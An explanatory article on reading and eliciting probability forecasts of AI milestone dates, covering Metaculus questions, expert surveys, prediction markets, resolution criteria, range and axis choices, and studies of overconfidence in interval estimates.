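# How forecasts of AI milestone dates are elicited and read: medians, quartiles and tail probabilities

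## What a forecast of a date contains

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some milestone are usually probability distributions over dates. The forecaster divides 100% probability among possible dates and the chance that the milestone never comes, rather than naming a single year. The public usually sees only a median and two quartiles, and sometimes the small probabilities at either end of the distribution.

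Metaculus, for example, is a website that pools its users' forecasts. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for the date on which somebody devises, tests and publicly announces such a system, roughly a single piece of software that passes a short list of set tests. By 31 August 2025, 1,674 people had made forecasts, and the question's page showed five numbers for their pooled forecast, which Metaculus calls the community prediction.

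| Line on the page | Figure | In words | As a point on F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2020 | 0.1% | One chance in a thousand that it had happened before the range begins | F(March 2020) = 0.001 |
| Lower quartile | 9 January 2026 | One chance in four that it happens by this date | F(9 January 2026) = 0.25 |
| Median | 19 April 2027 | An even chance that it happens by this date | F(19 April 2027) = 0.50 |
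| Upper quartile | 5 June 2030 | Three chances in four by this date, one in four later or never | F(5 June 2030) = 0.75 |
| After 2200 | 2.3% | The chance that it has still not happened when the range ends | F(2200) = 0.977 |

Medians, quartiles and tail probabilities are all points on one curve, the cumulative distribution. If T is the date on which the milestone happens, the curve F(t) gives the probability that T is no later than t. F can't fall as t moves later, because a milestone that has happened by May has also happened by June. The median is the date where F reaches one half, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates where it reaches one quarter and three quarters.

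For those three lines, Metaculus gives the dates that correspond to fixed probabilities. The outer two lines give the probabilities of a date before or after the question range, the fixed span of dates over which users draw their forecasts. In February 2025, the question's page listed that range as 27 March 2020 to 4 January 2200. The 0.1% before 2020 comes more from the way Metaculus records a distribution than from anyone's beliefs about that year. The 2.3% is an ordinary tail probability, a small probability placed on very late dates or "never".

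The chance that a date falls between two others is the difference between their cumulative probabilities: P(a < T ≤ b) = F(b) − F(a). The chance of a date between the median, 19 April 2027, and the upper quartile, 5 June 2030, is therefore 0.75 − 0.50, or 25%. The interquartile range, which runs from the lower quartile to the upper, contains 50% of the probability and is about four years and five months long here. The chance of a date between June 2030 and the end of the forecast's range is 0.977 − 0.75, or 22.7%.

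Estimating the probability for a period between the published points requires an assumption about the shape of the curve. For example, the calendar year 2028 lies wholly between the median and the upper quartile, a span of 1,143 days that holds 25% of the probability. If that probability were spread evenly, the chance of an announcement in 2028 would be 366/1,143 of that 25%, or about 8%. The spread is probably not quite even, so 8% is an approximation. The chart on the question's page shows the actual curve.

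The density at a date is the slope of F at that point, and it measures how thickly the probability lies around that date. In the fifteen months from the lower quartile to the median, the forecast has an average density of about 20 percentage points a year. From the median to the upper quartile it is 8 points a year, and from there to 2200 about 0.13. The area under the density over a range of dates or values is a probability, but the density is not, which confuses people when they hover over one of these charts. In an example on Metaculus's help pages, the community's density at the value 136 is 2.97 and one user's is 1.40, both above 1, the highest a probability can be. The cumulative view of the same chart is much easier to read. There, the user gives a 7% chance to a result below 136 and the community gives 83%.

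Five figures don't show how the probability is spread between and beyond the dates they give. Two people could agree on every line of the table and still disagree about whether the 22.7% after June 2030 falls mostly before 2040 or mostly after 2100. Nearly 25% of the probability lies between March 2020 and 9 January 2026, but on 31 August 2025 only 131 days of that period remained. If all of it fell in those 131 days, the density there would be close to 70 percentage points a year, more than three times the density over the following fifteen months. That seems implausible as a considered view. More likely, some of the probability was on dates already past, left there by people who had not revised their forecasts or who thought that an existing system already qualified.

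### Why not one date, or an average

A single date would leave out what most users of a forecast need. A ministry that takes two years to prepare a law needs to know the value of F at two years from now, which is the probability that the milestone will have been reached by then. A median later than that does not give this probability.

A forecaster can also have different reasons for different parts of a distribution. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 of an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He considers the earlier dates possible because AI may speed up its own development. He thinks the later ones could result from progress hitting a wall, or from a shortage of computing power around 2028. The probability he leaves for dates after 2045 reflects "a residual uncertainty that maybe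 I'm fundamentally wrong about everything" and some deference to people who expect slow change, rather than any particular mechanism. His median of 2034 alone doesn't show that he puts a 25% chance on 2027 or earlier and another 25% on dates after 2045.

Wide ranges in earlier forecasts prompted the Metaculus question. In its background text, Metaculus (2023) cites a survey whose pooled distribution had an interquartile range from 2040 to well past 2100, and hopes to narrow such intervals considerably. It also cites a survey in which half of the researchers put their 50% date at 2040 or earlier and a fifth put theirs at 2100 or later. These second figures show how far people's medians differ, not how unsure any one person is. Published ranges can describe either kind of spread, so it helps to check which. By August 2025 the range on the Metaculus page was narrow, but the median was still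 shifting. Two months later it was 17 October 2027, half a year later than in August.

The mean is nearly useless as a summary of dates like these. It is the sum of every possible date multiplied by its probability, so it depends heavily on how late the latest dates are, which the forecast doesn't specify. If the 2.3% probability after 2200 falls on average at the year 3000 instead of 2300, the mean moves later by 0.023 × 700, or about 16 years, while the median stays at 19 April 2027. If any of that 2.3% is assigned to "never", the mean has no finite value.

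If a forecast assigns probability p to the milestone never happening, the cumulative probability F levels off at 1 − p and does not reach 1. The median then exists only if p is below one half, and the upper quartile only if p is below one quarter.

Another remedy is to ask about "never" separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that did this. It defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

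Those three years are conditional on the 80%. To put them on the same footing as the Metaculus figures, multiply: about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065. The date with an even chance overall then falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, and not in 2050, the year most likely to end up in a headline. (The multiplication is rough, because each figure is a median over the panel and medians of separate answers need not multiply neatly.)

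### Who supplies the distributions

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Its forecasters are volunteers who enter their own distributions and may revise them until a question closes. The community prediction is a median of those forecasts that gives recent ones more weight and excludes bots by default. Forecasters mainly stand to gain a reputation, since Metaculus scores their forecasts once it knows the outcome and keeps a track record for each person. They can win money only in tournaments, where the most accurate share a prize pool; in January 2025 Metaculus was advertising two, with $10,000 and $25,000 in prizes. On a question that can stay open until 2200, these rewards give forecasters little incentive to be accurate about distant dates such as 2150, because they will not live to be scored on them.

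Surveys go to people chosen for what they know about AI. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues took part. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability, enough to fit a curve. The average of these curves gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a newer round the 50% year was 2042, five years earlier, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for that round and analysed 1,580 replies. Respondents answered in December 2024 and the results came out in September 2026, so the forecast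 was well over a year old when it was published.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is smaller and surveys the same people about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the public. When the answer is a quantity, respondents typically give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. An expert earns $166.67 per survey, a superforecaster $83.33 and a member of the public $8. The institute adds prizes for accuracy, scored so that people do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. Murphy and colleagues point out that earlier surveys, including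 the AI Impacts series, paid people the same regardless of how accurate their forecasts were.

Who agrees to answer matters at least as much as the pay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, cautions that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. But staff of the leading AI companies, whose chiefs have forecast human-level AI for 2026 to 2029, are scarce among respondents. They made up 18% of the people LEAP invited and 8% of those who answered, a gap that Murphy and colleagues correct for by weighting. Portfolio.hu notes that they are probably scarce in the newest AI Impacts round too, because their employers now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its addresses. Selection could therefore make the forecast dates either earlier or later.

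Prediction markets derive a probability from trades instead of asking forecasters for one. On Kalshi, a US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, anyone the platform admits can buy and sell contracts that typically pay a dollar if a stated event happens by a stated deadline. Someone who pays 30 cents for such a contract makes 70 cents if the event happens and loses the 30 cents if it does not, so buying is worthwhile, fees aside, for a person who thinks the chance is above 30%. Such trades move the price towards the traders' view of the probability, so the price is a rough estimate of F at the deadline. Each contract gives only one point on the curve, so estimating the distribution requires several contracts with different deadlines.

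Manifold works in a similar way but uses its own currency, so its traders compete mainly for standing. It also runs markets directly on dates, such as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its criteria from another Metaculus question about a more demanding kind of system. In April 2026 this market displayed a single "expected" value of 2036.38, or about the middle of May 2036. This value is a mean, and it is finite only because the market's scale has a last year, apparently 2100. A trader who believes the answer is "never" can express that only by pushing the value towards the end of the scale.

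## Defining the milestone and setting the range of dates

Before forecasters can assign probabilities to dates, someone has to define the milestone and choose the range of dates they may use. Both choices affect the published median and tails, but neither is visible in the headline figure.

### What has to happen

The resolution criteria of a question are the written conditions that decide whether and when the milestone counts as reached. For Metaculus's weakly general AI question, a republished copy of the text, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), gives four tests. A system must:

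- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell machine from human, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data (a later version drops this last limit);
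- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system has to do all of this. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game, so a bundle of specialised programs doesn't qualify. Either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers is enough. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. The answer is the date when a talk, paper or press release first described the system to the public, even if the vote comes much later. If a laboratory keeps a qualifying system secret for a year, the answer is therefore a year later.

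Metaculus's question about the "first general AI system" also requires a single unified system, but its tests need only be ones that at least some humans could pass, whereas the weaker question's tests should be easy for a typical graduate. In the version Metaculus showed in February 2026, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it. Given suitable robotic hardware, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from human-readable instructions. It must also average at least 90% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from many academic fields. Manifold's copy of the criteria also requires the system to solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming problems, with one attempt at each.

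That copy also has a stricter MMLU rule, which requires at least 75% in every subject as well as a 90% average. Metaculus appears to have relaxed the rule at some point. A looser rule makes early dates more likely even if AI has not progressed, so anyone comparing this question's medians from different years should also compare the wording.

Joining requirements with "and" pushes the date back, because the milestone can't be reached until the last test is passed. F, the probability of reaching it by a given date, is therefore no higher than the lowest of the separate probabilities for the four tests, and is usually lower. If each test has an 80% chance of being passed by 2030 and the four are independent, the chance that all of them are passed by then is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Requiring a single system to pass all four can only reduce that chance.

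Metaculus has separate questions on some of these abilities, which allows a rough comparison. In October 2025, the median on *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, based on 175 people's forecasts. The median for the whole general AI question was June 2033, based on about 1,800 people's forecasts. Because the numbers of forecasters and the details of the Turing tests differ, the four-year gap is only suggestive. The extra delay presumably comes from the other tests, or from needing one system to pass them all. The model car test is a likely cause. A summary on Longterm Wiki, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 as examples of current systems, puts them closest to passing the language and reasoning tests and well behind on robotics and coding. Its judgement on coding is probably more out of date than its judgement on robotics.

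The last unmet condition of the weakly general AI question may be a test on a 1980s Atari video game. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, that only this test remained. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires a single system to pass every test, but GPT-4.5, the newest of the three, could presumably pass the other two tests as well.

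*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an essay written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, considers the Turing test the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with opponents. In the 2018 finals, four judges questioned four bots and four humans over four rounds of 25 minutes, and could press on any weakness they found. A silver medal required a bot to fool half the judges. When the essay appeared, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all the criteria by July 2024, but the essay found it hard to imagine how one could. The question was still open more than a year after that date.

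### Typical faults in the wording

A forecast can also depend on whether anyone bothers to run the test. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* calls this a trivial pathway. Its example is a question about when an AI would play Angry Birds better than any human without hardcoded knowledge. Few people were entering the yearly competition, so the date depended on whether someone with money and competence took an interest, and hardly at all on the game's difficulty. *Montezuma's Revenge* and the Ferrari have the same weakness, since no company needs either to sell a product. On the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which then stood at 29%, one trader bet on "no", citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system rule.

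Conversely, a system can meet the wording of a milestone without being what the author had in mind. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would …*, a critique of the weakly general AI criteria, describes a hypothetical case in which someone fine-tunes a single language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the Atari game. The model would count as unified because the same weights would handle all three tasks and it could talk about each of them, yet it might be worse than before at everything else. The critique has a point, because the word "unified" excludes a set of separate programs joined together but doesn't require ability beyond the listed tests.

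Parallel Forecast gives a cruder example. A question on whether a government will nationalise an AI laboratory could resolve as "yes" if the US government took over Ford to rescue its car factories, because Ford had a self-driving research division. A small change in a threshold can also move the date a long way. The date when machines can do 100% of jobs may be far later than the date for 99.999%, because of a few odd occupations that nobody cares about. The *Montezuma's Revenge* milestone has this problem to some extent, since it requires all 24 rooms.

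The clairvoyance test catches many of these faults before a question opens. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* takes the test from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. The writer imagines giving the question to someone who can see the future. If that person couldn't say for certain whether the criteria had been met, the question fails. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because it doesn't explain how to tell such a goal from one the creators supplied. The guidelines suggest replacing such a question with several narrow ones that can each be tested.

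The SAT requirement passes this check easily, but the Turing test requirement passes less clearly. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, in a different format without judges, so even a clairvoyant might be unsure whether some future conversation is "of the type that would win" it. Tying the milestone to the prize itself is worse, as in Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which opened two years after the last contest. In March 2025 Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous, a label for cases in which the facts are too unclear to settle. Nobody receives a score in such cases. The guidelines advise writers to name a fallback in case a source disappears.

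They also let only Metaculus's administrators resolve a question, a rule that the weakly general AI question would now break by providing for a vote by its author and two experts. For its most important questions, Metaculus can instead name a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to decide. Naming the judges in advance doesn't clarify vague wording, but it lets forecasters know whose interpretation they have to predict.

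The question's title also needs care, because many people read nothing else. Metaculus gives its moderators a checklist that includes checking whether the title overstates or understates the criteria. "Weakly general AI" is a loose name for four tests and the requirement that a single unified system pass them all, and an article that shortens it to "AGI" describes the criteria even less precisely.

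### Where the range ends, and whether it is open

Each end of the question range has either a closed or an open bound. Forecasters can't place probability beyond a closed bound, which suits a quantity that can't go further, such as a vote share between 0% and 100%. If the bound is open, they can place some probability beyond it, and the question can also resolve there. The total they place there is the outside-range probability, which isn't divided among specific dates.

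In 2018 Metaculus introduced open bounds, which let forecasters put probability outside a question's range. Under the old system, someone who thought an event might never happen had to put that probability on some date inside the range. Metaculus' announcement, *Numerical question updates*, gives the example of a question about supersonic passenger transport. Any date after 2030 would earn the same points, so a forecaster could treat everything beyond that bound as "never". With an open upper bound, a forecast of the date also gives a probability that the milestone comes by the end of the range.

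The label "never" covers every outcome beyond the upper bound, including the milestone arriving later. Metaculus asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, with an upper bound of 29 March 2022. It resolved the question as "later than 29 March 2022", and the booster flew in April 2023. A forecaster who expected a year's delay and one who expected the company to abandon the project would both have put their probability beyond the bound.

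Some markets label this category with an ordinary year. On *AGI When?*, a Manifold market, the last answer is 2049. When a trader asked what people who expect no AGI before 2050 should choose, another replied that the market would resolve to 2049 if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2048. Traders therefore treat 2049 as "2049 or later". A reader who took the 2049 price at face value would think traders expected a sudden burst of progress that year.

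The Metaculus guidelines advise writers to set a range that covers most possible outcomes, including ones that seem unlikely, but is no wider than necessary. They also advise leaving an end of the range open if there is even a small chance that the value will fall beyond it.

For AI milestones, the first two are hard to satisfy together. On 31 August 2025, the weakly general AI question had an even chance of resolving within 20 months, which is less than 1% of its 180-year range, but 2.3% of the probability lay beyond 2200. An open upper bound makes a shorter range acceptable, but the forecast still can't distinguish between dates beyond that range.

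In August 2025, the Metaculus forecast for the general AI question had a lower quartile of 28 November 2027, a median of July 2032 and an upper quartile of December 2041, with 1.4% of the probability after 2199. The table shows what a reader of this forecast would lose if the range ended earlier. The last column divides a range beginning in 2020 into 200 equal steps, the number Metaculus uses.

| Upper bound | Outside-range probability | What a reader could learn about late dates | Length of one step |
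|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Slightly over 25% | No date for the upper quartile; 2045, 2150 and "never" look alike | 37 days |
| 2100 | Between 1.4% and 25% | The upper quartile, and how the rest of this century compares with everything after it | 146 days |
| 2200 | About 1.4% | As above, plus how much falls in the next century | 329 days |

A bound of 2040 would suit a company planning its next five years, but it would be a poor choice for a pension fund or for anyone trying to find out whether forecasters expect slow progress or none. The right bound depends on who will use the forecast, and a writer with no particular user in mind probably does best with 2100.

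Metaculus seems to have moved towards the middle of the table. By 26 February 2026 the scale on the question's page ran from 2020 to 2079, with a median of April 2033. If 2079 is the new upper bound, the probability assigned to later dates now covers 120 years that used to lie inside the range, so it is not comparable with the earlier 1.4%.

### What a wide range costs

Metaculus stores each distribution as 201 values of F, which divide the range into 200 steps and include both ends. On an even axis covering 180 years, each step lasts 0.9 years, or about 11 months. A forecaster who expects a milestone within two years has just over two steps to cover that period, and so cannot separate a spring release from an autumn one.

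A second limit makes this worse. According to Metaculus's API guide, F may rise by at most 0.2 per step. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the milestone will come within a year can't enter that forecast on an evenly spaced axis of 180 years, because F takes at least four and a half steps, or about four years, to reach 0.9.

A logarithmic axis repairs most of the damage. It measures each date by its distance from a fixed "zero point" before the range begins, and each step multiplies that distance by the same factor. Take a range from 2020 to 2200 with a zero point in 2018. The distance grows from 2 years to 182, a factor of 91, so each of the 200 steps multiplies it by 91^(1/200), or about 1.023. Early steps are short and late ones long:

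| | Even axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 329 days | 17 days |
| Step two years into the range | 329 days | 33 days |
| Last step | 329 days | About 4 years |
| Steps in the first two years | 2 | 31 |

Steps of four years near 2200 do no harm, since nobody has a view on whether a milestone will come in 2191 or 2194.

A question's data record shows whether its axis is logarithmic or linear. The zero_point field sets the logarithmic scale, as a guide on skills.sh explains, and an empty field means the axis is linear. The field is empty, for example, in the record for *What will world real GDP growth per capita be* (RyanBeck, 2022), whose range runs from −5% to 10%.

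The published quartiles for the weakly general AI question hint that its axis is logarithmic. On an even axis, the 25% probability between 9 January 2026 and 19 April 2027 would fill 1.4 steps, at nearly 18% a step. That is close to the limit of 20% a step, which is suspicious for a forecast pooled from 1,674 people. The figures are still possible on either axis, and only the zero_point field would show which one the question uses.

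### When the range begins in the past

When the weakly general AI question opened on 18 January 2020, its lower bound was about two months ahead. The bound has not changed since, so on a logarithmic axis the finest steps now cover dates that have already passed. In the worked example above, nearly 60 of the 200 steps would lie in the past by the end of August 2025, and the steps around that date would each span two months.

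Stale forecasts account for only some of the probability on past dates. The answer is the date of the first public description, so judges could decide in 2027 that a system described in 2025 had already qualified.

Half of a forecast's probability can fall on dates that have already passed. In late August 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), a question about MMLU, was 18 August 2025. In November, the lower quartile was 31 December 2024, the median was 5 January 2026 and the upper quartile was 26 May 2027.

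A reader who is sure that no system has yet qualified can remove the past dates and rescale what remains:

P(T ≤ t, given T > now) = (F(t) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

If the probability is spread evenly between the quartiles, F was about 0.47 in mid-November 2025. Adding half of the remaining 0.53 gives about 0.73, which F reaches in April 2027. This reader's median is therefore more than a year later than the stated median.

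Over the same three months, the probability assigned to dates after December 2039 rose from 1.0% to 6.3%. Only about 90 people had forecast on the question, so a few new forecasts could have moved the figure, and some forecasters may have doubted that anyone would ever publish a result in the form the criteria require. It seems unlikely that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI performance on multiple-choice tests.

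Probability below an open lower bound can also be hard to interpret. In the Loebner medal question, 10.4% of the probability lay before 20 October 2021, less than four weeks after the question opened and two years after the contest had ended. Only five people had made forecasts. The GDP question resolves below its lower bound if no humans are left alive. Parallel Forecast warns about such questions because a forecaster who gives extinction more than the minimum probability can never collect the reward for being right.

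### Deadlines instead of a range

A question writer can avoid the date axis by asking a set of yes/no questions, such as whether the milestone will happen by the end of 2027, by 2030 or by 2040. Each answer gives one point on F, at a date the writer chose because somebody needs a forecast for it. The early questions also resolve soon, so forecasters learn how they did without waiting until 2200. Prediction markets do the same with a contract ladder, a set of yes/no contracts with successive deadlines.

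However, the answers may not form a proper curve. Metaculus can group related questions on one page, but it scores each separately and lets people answer only some of them. If different people answer different questions, the group could show 40% by 2030 and 38% by 2032, which is impossible for a single F. A set of deadlines also gives no information about the years between them or after the last one.

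Another problem with fixed deadlines, described in Foretell's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021), is that the same probability implies a higher monthly risk as the deadline approaches. Foretell, a forecasting platform for policymakers and analysts, had been asking whether Chinese forces would fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea by 30 September. A forecast of 10% on 1 July implies a risk of about 3.5% a month, while the same forecast on 15 September implies about 19% a month. Pooling the two forecasts therefore combines very different estimates of the monthly risk.

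Foretell's solution was a rolling question, whose deadline moves with the calendar. Forecasters estimate the chance that the event will happen in the six months starting with the following month. If nothing happens, the platform scores the forecasts from month 1 at the end of month 7, those from month 2 at the end of month 8, and so on. If the event happens in month 9, the forecasts from months 3 to 8 resolve as "yes" and those from months 1 and 2 as "no". Forecasts from different months are then comparable, so a rise from 5% to 10% means that people think the risk has gone up.

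Foretell designed the rolling question for continuing risks such as a naval clash, but an AI milestone happens for the first time only once. Until then, a rolling question works well as a warning that the milestone may be near, though it is a weak guide to later dates. A 10% chance every six months would put the median 3.3 years away, since 0.9 raised to the power 6.6 is about one half, but this assumes a constant risk, which few AI forecasters expect. Anyone who needs forecasts for later dates still has to ask about them directly, using a range that extends far enough or a later deadline.

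## Judging the quartiles and the extreme dates

Once a forecaster knows what counts as the milestone and which dates the range allows, they turn a loose belief such as "probably in the 2030s" into points on the cumulative distribution. Five dates are enough for a usable curve: the lower quartile, the median, the upper quartile and two extreme dates, by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 5% and a 95% chance of having happened. Someone who gives "never" more than a 5% chance has no 95% date, and instead writes down a probability for everything after the range ends.

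Suppose that in October 2026 a forecaster takes up Metaculus's general AI question, the one with the adversarial Turing test and the model Ferrari. A workable order is:

1. Reread the criteria and note the chance that no system will ever meet them, say 3%.
2. Choose the early extreme, say the end of 2027.
3. Choose the late extreme, say 2090.
4. Find the median by comparing bets, say the end of 2033.
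5. Divide each half in the same way to get the quartiles, say the ends of 2030 and 2041.
6. Try to explain an outcome beyond each extreme, work out the yearly chance that each interval implies, and revise.

Statisticians call this elicitation. A facilitator usually questions a group of experts, but a scientist can also act as both facilitator and expert, as O'Hagan (2019) notes in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. He and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, a free package of templates and software for such sessions. According to its website, SHELF needs only trivial changes for a single expert.

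### Why the extremes come first

Facilitators who use SHELF begin with the lower and upper limits, whereas most people would start with a best guess and then allow for error on either side. *A web-based tool for eliciting probability distributions from experts* (Morris, Oakley and Crowe, 2014) describes an online tool based on SHELF. In this tool, the boxes for the limits come before the choice of method for the rest of the distribution. The expert can then give quartiles, for example, or use the roulette method, which involves spreading counters over a row of bins.

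The IDEA protocol, which grew out of Australian work on biosecurity, uses the same order. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, has each expert give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for their confidence that the truth lies between the limits. The word "plausible" discourages limits too wide to be informative. The percentage normally has to be between 50 and 100, because an expert who gives 40% is claiming that the truth probably lies outside the limits, which is rarely what the expert believes.

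Hemming and colleagues give two reasons for starting with the extremes. It makes experts look for evidence that would support an extreme value, and it keeps the best guess from acting as an anchor, a number from which people adjust too little. O'Hagan demonstrated anchoring on about 180 people who took his courses. They judged the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had called themselves Muslim in the 2011 census, and the probability that more than 2 million had. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both.

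Starting with the extreme dates reduces anchoring but does not remove it, because the extremes can act as anchors too. A forecaster who thinks only about 2090 before choosing a median will probably choose one that is too late, so it helps to set both extremes before moving inwards. Published medians are also anchors. Hemming and colleagues hold back background information until the experts have made a first estimate, and a lone forecaster can do something similar by writing down five dates before looking at anyone else's.

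The four IDEA answers don't give a set of quartiles. If someone answers 2028, 2060, 2035 and 70%, the remaining 30% could lie mostly before 2028 or mostly after 2060. Hemming and colleagues also don't specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or the most likely value. With a long tail of late dates, the most likely year can be well before the median, so treating one as the other may shift the forecast by years.

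### Comparing bets

To test the median, the forecaster imagines two tickets. One pays £100 if the milestone has happened by the end of 2033, and the other pays the same if it has not. If she prefers the first ticket, her median is earlier than the end of 2033. She moves the date until she doesn't care which ticket she gets.

Both tickets should pay on the same day. Otherwise, the prospect of early payment will make the first one more attractive. The forecaster also has to ignore how much the money would be worth to her, because someone who expects advanced AI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, has a reason to prefer the second ticket regardless of the odds.

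For the lower quartile, she compares a ticket that pays £100 if the milestone is reached by the end of 2030 with a draw from a bag of one red ball and three white ones, where red pays the same £100. If she prefers the ticket, she thinks the chance is above 25% and should choose an earlier date. For the upper quartile, she compares the same draw with a ticket that pays if the milestone is reached after 2041 or never. If she prefers that ticket, the quartile should be later.

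Testing all three dates together is quicker. They divide the future into four parts: up to the end of 2030, 2031 to 2033, 2034 to 2041, and after 2041 or never. She should be equally willing to bet on any of the four. She should also be as willing to bet on the interquartile range, 2031 to 2041, as on everything outside it.

Bets are less helpful at the extremes, where few people can feel the difference between a 1-in-20 chance and a 1-in-50 chance. The forecaster can instead imagine that the outcome has already fallen beyond the bound and try to explain it. For example, if no system has qualified by 2091, the explanation might be that nobody bothered to have a robot build the car, and if the milestone came in the summer of 2027, it might be that a robotics company staged the tests as publicity. If a good explanation comes to mind at once, the bound is probably too close to the median, but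 if every explanation needs several unlikely events, it may be far enough out.

This check has some experimental support. In experiments by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people chose between two answers to a question and said how sure they were. They were less sure if they had first considered evidence against their choice. But a vivid story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is, so the number of explanations a person can invent is a poor measure of its probability.

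### How narrow people's ranges are

Without guidance, most people give ranges that are too narrow. O'Hagan cites studies in which as few as 65% of "95%" intervals contained the true value. In a date forecast, this error makes the early extreme too late and the late extreme too early.

The wording of the request has some effect on overconfidence. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, compared two ways of getting an 80% interval. Some people gave both ends at once. Others answered a separate question for each end, giving one number with a 90% chance of being below the truth and another with a 90% chance of being above it. According to *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), people were more overconfident when they gave both ends at once. Separate questions may make people search their memory twice and find different evidence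 each time.

The improvement was modest. Soll and Klayman also report that intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as people's knowledge warranted. For example, a forecaster whose evidence justified a 25-year range would give a 10-year range.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the whole range of possible answers into bins and had people assign a probability to each, with a total of 100%. They then calculated the 90% interval that these probabilities implied.

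| What people estimated | Number of people | 90% intervals containing the truth, given directly | 90% intervals containing the truth, worked out from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh's high temperature a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Washington's high temperature a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which 20th-century US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

Bins did better each time, but they came close to the intended 90% only in Pittsburgh. The Pittsburgh participants also gave separate lower and upper bounds, which contained the truth 74% of the time, no better than a single range. So separate bounds don't reliably produce the benefit that Soll and Klayman found.

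The test on presidents is the closest in form to a forecast of a date. Its bins were the ten decades of the century. The intervals Haran and colleagues derived from the bins averaged 36 years, compared with 18 for those people gave directly. People who had used bins first later gave wider direct intervals than people who had not, about 21 years compared with 16. Haran and colleagues took this as a sign that using bins had changed how people thought about the question.

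Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected a simpler explanation, that people given a row of bins may put a little probability in each because the task seems to call for it, even in bins they consider impossible. That would widen the interval without making them less sure.

Their ten preregistered studies therefore measured confidence separately, in the same way for everyone. In one of them, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then filled in eight bins, some gave a 90% interval and some did neither. On a new page, all of them rated their confidence and estimated the chance that their prediction was within five points. They also chose between a guaranteed 20 cents and a bet on their own prediction that paid 40 cents.

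Across the ten studies, bins usually raised confidence and sometimes had no effect, although Hu and Simmons had expected them to reduce it. Bins apparently raised confidence because filling them in reinforced what people already believed. Hu and Simmons also failed to reproduce the carry-over from bins to later intervals, and several further attempts to lower people's confidence had no effect or backfired. Among the football fans, the width of someone's interval was barely correlated with whether they would bet on their prediction (−0.05 and −0.11).

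Both sets of results can be true. Haran and colleagues' wider intervals did contain the truth more often, whatever people's motives for filling the outer bins, and readers of published quartiles need intervals that do so. But if people fill bins partly because the bins are offered, whoever designs the bins partly determines the forecast.

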